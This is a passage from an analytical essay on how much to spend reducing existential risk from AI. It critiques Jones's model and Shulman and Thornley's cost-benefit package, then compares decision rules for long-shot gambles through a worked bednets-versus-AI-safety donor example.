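At the baseline the left side is 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of survival and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending nothing is also best in every row of the table except the last, where the best share becomes 4.9%. It would be best in about 85% of simulation runs instead of 33%.

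The corrected model can still justify spending on AI safety. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the median answer in one of the surveys Jones cites, the best amount to spend would be 8.3% of GDP, even with no concern for future generations. The break-even risk is 2.4%. The answer now depends on how large the risk is in the next decade or so and how much of it money can remove, which are both easier to investigate than the hazard rate in the year 3000. It also depends on whether the next generation counts, but assuming that people want grandchildren is much more modest than assuming 10²⁴ future lives.

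In later slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. If the United States spent that every year for ten years, the spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.045 percentage points to be worth its cost, counting only American lives saved. The baseline's assumptions about effectiveness imply a cut of only 0.011 points. The first and best projects could easily do better, since the baseline describes spending on the scale of a whole year's GDP, but someone has to show that they would. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

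### What else the model leaves out

The economist Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that people knew during the pandemic what the threat was and what staying at home cost, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. (The date on the slides must be a mistake, since they discuss the 2025 paper.) Jones's rough calculation assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, whereas the baseline result implies a cut of about 0.28%. Lashkari compares the results, which are about $1,000 per person under the first assumption and nearly $14,000 under the second.

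He also doubts the survey-based risk estimates, partly because some critics think the best-known survey was designed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. The model also omits the choice of how fast to develop AI. It treats that pace as fixed, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect it. Slowing down may cost less than paying for repairs, or it may cost far more in lost growth.

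The model includes only one decision, although in practice people will learn more about the danger as AI spreads and can change course. It also counts extinction only as the deaths of everyone alive, and leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of power. Finally, Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Someone with strong ambiguity aversion considers a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. If the range for AI extinction ran from 0.1% to 5%, that person would usually plan for 5%. This would raise spending, but it would also give great influence to whoever sets the top of the range.

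### A cheaper package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for a much smaller amount of money. They combine Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next century. At a constant rate, these imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

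They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

- A cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
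- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to people alive today.

The package therefore passes without any value on future generations or foreigners. It breaks even for living Americans at a cut of 0.077 points.

Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs. About $300 billion of that is for defence against pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

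They assume that $400 billion would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would remove less than 0.005 points, about a twentieth as much. They defend their figure by appealing to plausibility, asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems reasonable for a package aimed at three different dangers, but it is still a judgement about a small probability.

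Shulman and Thornley also give a political reason for leaving out the far future. An argument based on astronomical numbers of future lives "overshoots", because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies for a minuscule reduction in risk. Voters wouldn't accept that, so a democratic government can't use the argument to set policy. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would add projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, only to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.

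### A choice that needs the tail

Some choices do depend on the distant future. Suppose a donor can spend $4 million on either bednets or an AI safety project. The bednets would save 1,000 lives, which the donor treats as certain for simplicity. The project would have a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction. If humanity survives, the donor expects 10¹⁶ future lives, which is Bostrom's figure for a billion people living on Earth at a time for a billion years.

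If the donor counts only the eight billion people alive today, the AI project saves 0.8 lives in expectation, far fewer than bednets would. Including future people raises the project's figure to a million, a thousand times as many as bednets would save. The donor therefore has to decide how to treat the one-in-ten-billion chance on which the project's estimates depend.

### Accepting expected value

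A donor who maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the AI project. The same rule works well in insurance and medicine, where nobody finds it strange. Orthodox decision theory recommends maximising expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. Theorems support this by showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

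But as Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations*, those theorems don't require the utility function to count every life equally. A consistent person can care less and less about each additional life saved, so it takes a further argument to show that maximizing expected utility means maximizing the expected number of lives saved.

One possible reason to maximise expected value is that someone who does so over many independent gambles will almost certainly end up ahead. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people think about a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for a hospital that treats thousands of patients but much weaker for the donor. Someone who made 1,000 grants like this one would have about a one in ten million chance of achieving anything,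 and would have passed up saving a million lives with bednets.

The main drawback of the rule is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is always better than a certain modest one. If someone offers the donor a 10⁻³⁰ chance of creating Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, the expected gain is 10²² lives, and under the rule the donor should drop the AI project too. The donor's money then goes to whoever describes the largest payoff, unless the donor can show that credence should fall faster than the claimed payoff grows.

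### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The donor could instead treat any chance below, say, one in a million as zero. The AI project then has no value, and the donor would choose bednets. The best argument for this rule is that it prevents fanaticism without changing ordinary decisions much. Most people already ignore remote possibilities, and many would find it bizarre to organise their lives around a one in ten billion chance.

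It is hard to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $1 billion cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is above the threshold. If 250 donors give $4 million each instead, each grant cuts the risk by only one in 25 million, so every donor ignores it and nobody funds the work. An analyst can also bring a 2% chance of extinction below the threshold by dividing it into 100,000 equally likely detailed stories, each with a probability of one in five million. A driver who ignored every per-trip risk below one in a million would hardly ever put on a seat belt, although the risk over a lifetime of driving is large.

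Applying the threshold to a whole programme or a lifetime of similar choices removes some of these problems, but the donor must then decide what belongs in the programme. The threshold is also arbitrary. A project just above one in a million can be worth astronomically more than an otherwise identical project just below it.

### Capping the value at stake

A third option is to keep every probability but limit how much any outcome can be worth. If the donor caps the value of a future at 10¹² lives, the AI project is worth 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹² = 100 lives, which is less than the bednets are worth. With a cap above 10¹³ lives, the AI project is worth more.

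The cap prevents fanaticism because payoffs can't keep growing to make up for ever smaller probabilities. It also leaves choices with smaller stakes almost unchanged and is consistent with the theorems behind expected utility. A smooth limit, where each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before, would work better than a sudden one.

The main drawback of a cap on value is that it makes a donor indifferent to gains near or beyond it. A donor with a cap of 10¹² lives sees no difference between a future with a trillion happy lives and one with a thousand times as many. A cap on negative value likewise makes the donor indifferent to adding more suffering to a future that is already bad enough to reach it. If the cap applies to the total value of the universe, the importance of saving a child could depend on how many happy aliens already exist.

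Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers bounded value and risk aversion as responses to a related problem, in which the uncertainty is about morality itself. When someone averages across moral theories, enormous stakes under one theory can determine their decisions even if they think that theory is almost certainly false. Capping value in one theory doesn't solve this if another theory has no cap.

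### Using stochastic dominance

Tarsney's alternative starts from a principle that almost nobody disputes, which is that one shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible level of payoff, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. On a fair coin toss, a ticket that pays $2 for tails dominates one that pays $1 for heads. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the first gives any chance of $2. Choosing the $1 ticket would be hard to defend, even though it pays on heads, when the other ticket pays nothing.

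Tarsney proposes that any option is permissible unless another one dominates it. At first this rule seems far too weak. Bednets are more likely to save at least one life, but the AI project is more likely to save a billion, so neither dominates the other.

If a donor cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much there is already, a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of losing one can dominate doing nothing, meaning that it gives a better chance of reaching any target level of total value. Saving two lives helps if the rest of the universe falls short of the target by up to two lives. Losing one hurts if the rest of the universe is above the target by less than one. If the donor's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the first case is almost twice as likely as the second, whatever the target, so the gamble is more likely to help than to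 hurt.

Tarsney calculates how close this comes to expected value. He assumes the donor is 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of a central estimate, with probabilities falling exponentially on both sides. The table shows how likely the gain must be if there is a 50% chance of losing one life.

| Possible gain | Probability at which expected value favours the gamble | Probability at which it dominates doing nothing |
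|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules almost agree on the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot, one requires twelve times the probability that the other does. If a rare payoff grows while its probability shrinks in proportion, the expected value stays the same, but the gamble eventually stops dominating.

The donor's choice can go through the same calculation. Let ρ be the average distance of the background value from its central estimate. In the lower tail, if the background falls short of a target at all, the chance that it falls short by less than 1,000 lives is about 1,000/ρ. That is how often saving 1,000 lives makes up the shortfall. If the AI project succeeds, it makes up practically any shortfall, but it succeeds only once in ten billion tries. The AI project therefore dominates bednets if

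10⁻¹⁰ > 1,000/ρ, or ρ > 10¹³ lives

Both options are permissible if ρ is 10⁹, but choosing bednets is irrational if ρ is 10¹⁵. The break-even value for the cap is also 10¹³, because a payoff much larger than the background uncertainty counts as roughly equal to it.

Tarsney considers a spread of a billion lives a conservative minimum. Nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings it contains, and he thinks the right figure is probably much higher. With a spread of a billion, a gamble whose chance of success is below about one in a billion can never dominate saving one life for certain, however large the prize. With a much larger spread, the rule requires taking some gambles that look fanatical. He accepts this because he thinks the argument for dominance is stronger than intuitions about such gambles.

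The principle ranks only some pairs of options, which is both its main strength and its main weakness. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave so many pairs unranked and prefers to use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. For the donor with ρ at a billion, the principle gives no ranking. When it does give one, the ranking depends on a guess about distant galaxies that the grant can't affect. The method also assumes that the total value is finite, and Tarsney admits he has little to say about an infinite universe.

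| Rule | Donor's choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | AI project, by 1,000 to 1 | Fewer than 10¹³ future lives |
| Ignore chances below one in a million | Bednets | A threshold below one in ten billion |
| Cap of 10¹² lives | Bednets, by 10 to 1 | A cap above 10¹³ lives |
| Stochastic dominance, ρ of a billion lives | Either | ρ above 10¹³ lives |

All four rules have serious problems. Expected value is the best default when the probability of making a difference is well above the level at which people start to doubt the rule, because all four then tend to agree. For the donor, whose chance of making a difference is one in ten billion, no argument here is strong enough to show that giving to bednets instead would be a mistake. It makes sense to look first for a project with a higher chance of success.

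### Planning across scenarios

A government can also plan without relying on a single average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and look for actions that work reasonably well in most of them.

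Some actions would help whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other actions make sense on only one timeline, and the review recommends that planners say so. It also ties the timing of each response to a different kind of evidence. The timing of security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests before release. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, provided the government has already built the system for delivering it.

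The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for planners to work with, built from six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, effects on jobs, and global cooperation. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while companies race and neglect safety. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test a policy by adding it to each scenario and seeing what goes wrong.

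This is useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Suppose officials are comparing two safety programmes with doing nothing. The figures below are invented net benefits in billions of pounds.

| Programme | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | −1 | +20 |
| Large | −10 | +50 |

The modest programme does reasonably well in both futures. But if these are the only two possibilities, doing nothing has a higher average when the chance of Take-Off is below 5%, and the large programme does when it is above 23%. Officials who choose the modest programme are acting as though the chance is between those figures. They have to estimate it themselves, because the Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its scenarios.

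They could avoid probabilities altogether by minimising their greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result they get and the best they could have had. They would then choose the large programme, which has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 30 for the modest one and 50 for none. They would choose it even if Take-Off had a one in a billion chance, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. A rule like this can be even more fanatical than expected value. The AGI review similarly warns that the popular argument that being underprepared is worse than being overprepared can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

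The UK scenarios also stop at 2030, so they can't help a donor decide how much weight to give the next billion years.

### A template for reporting the estimate

Whichever rule the decision-maker prefers, the analyst can report the estimate so that others can apply their own. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for the donor's choice.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Options and cost | Bednets or an AI safety project, $4 million |
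| Result for people alive today | Bednets 1,000 lives, AI project 0.8 |
| Result with the future included | Bednets 1,000 lives, AI project 1 million |
| Tail share, with the cut-off | Over 99.99% of the AI project's value comes from people not yet born |
| Probability that the action makes the difference, and its source | One in ten billion, the donor's judgement |
| Probability that it backfires | Not estimated; bednets win if it exceeds 99.9% of the chance of success |
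| Assumptions that create the tail | A billion people at a time, surviving on Earth for a billion years |
| Bound on the total, and the effect of moving it | Ending the future after a million years instead of a billion produces a tie |
| Break-even value | 10¹³ future lives |
| Decision rule, and what other rules recommend | Expected value favours the AI project; a threshold of one in a million or a cap of 10¹² lives favours bednets |
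| Evidence that would change the choice, and when to check | Whether similar projects have changed how AI companies behave; review in one year |

If there isn't room for the whole table, the analyst should at least report the result for people alive today, the probability that the action makes the difference, and the break-even value. In the example, readers can see from those three numbers that the case for the AI project depends on a very long future and a willingness to act on a one in ten billion chance. They couldn't learn either from "1 million expected lives".
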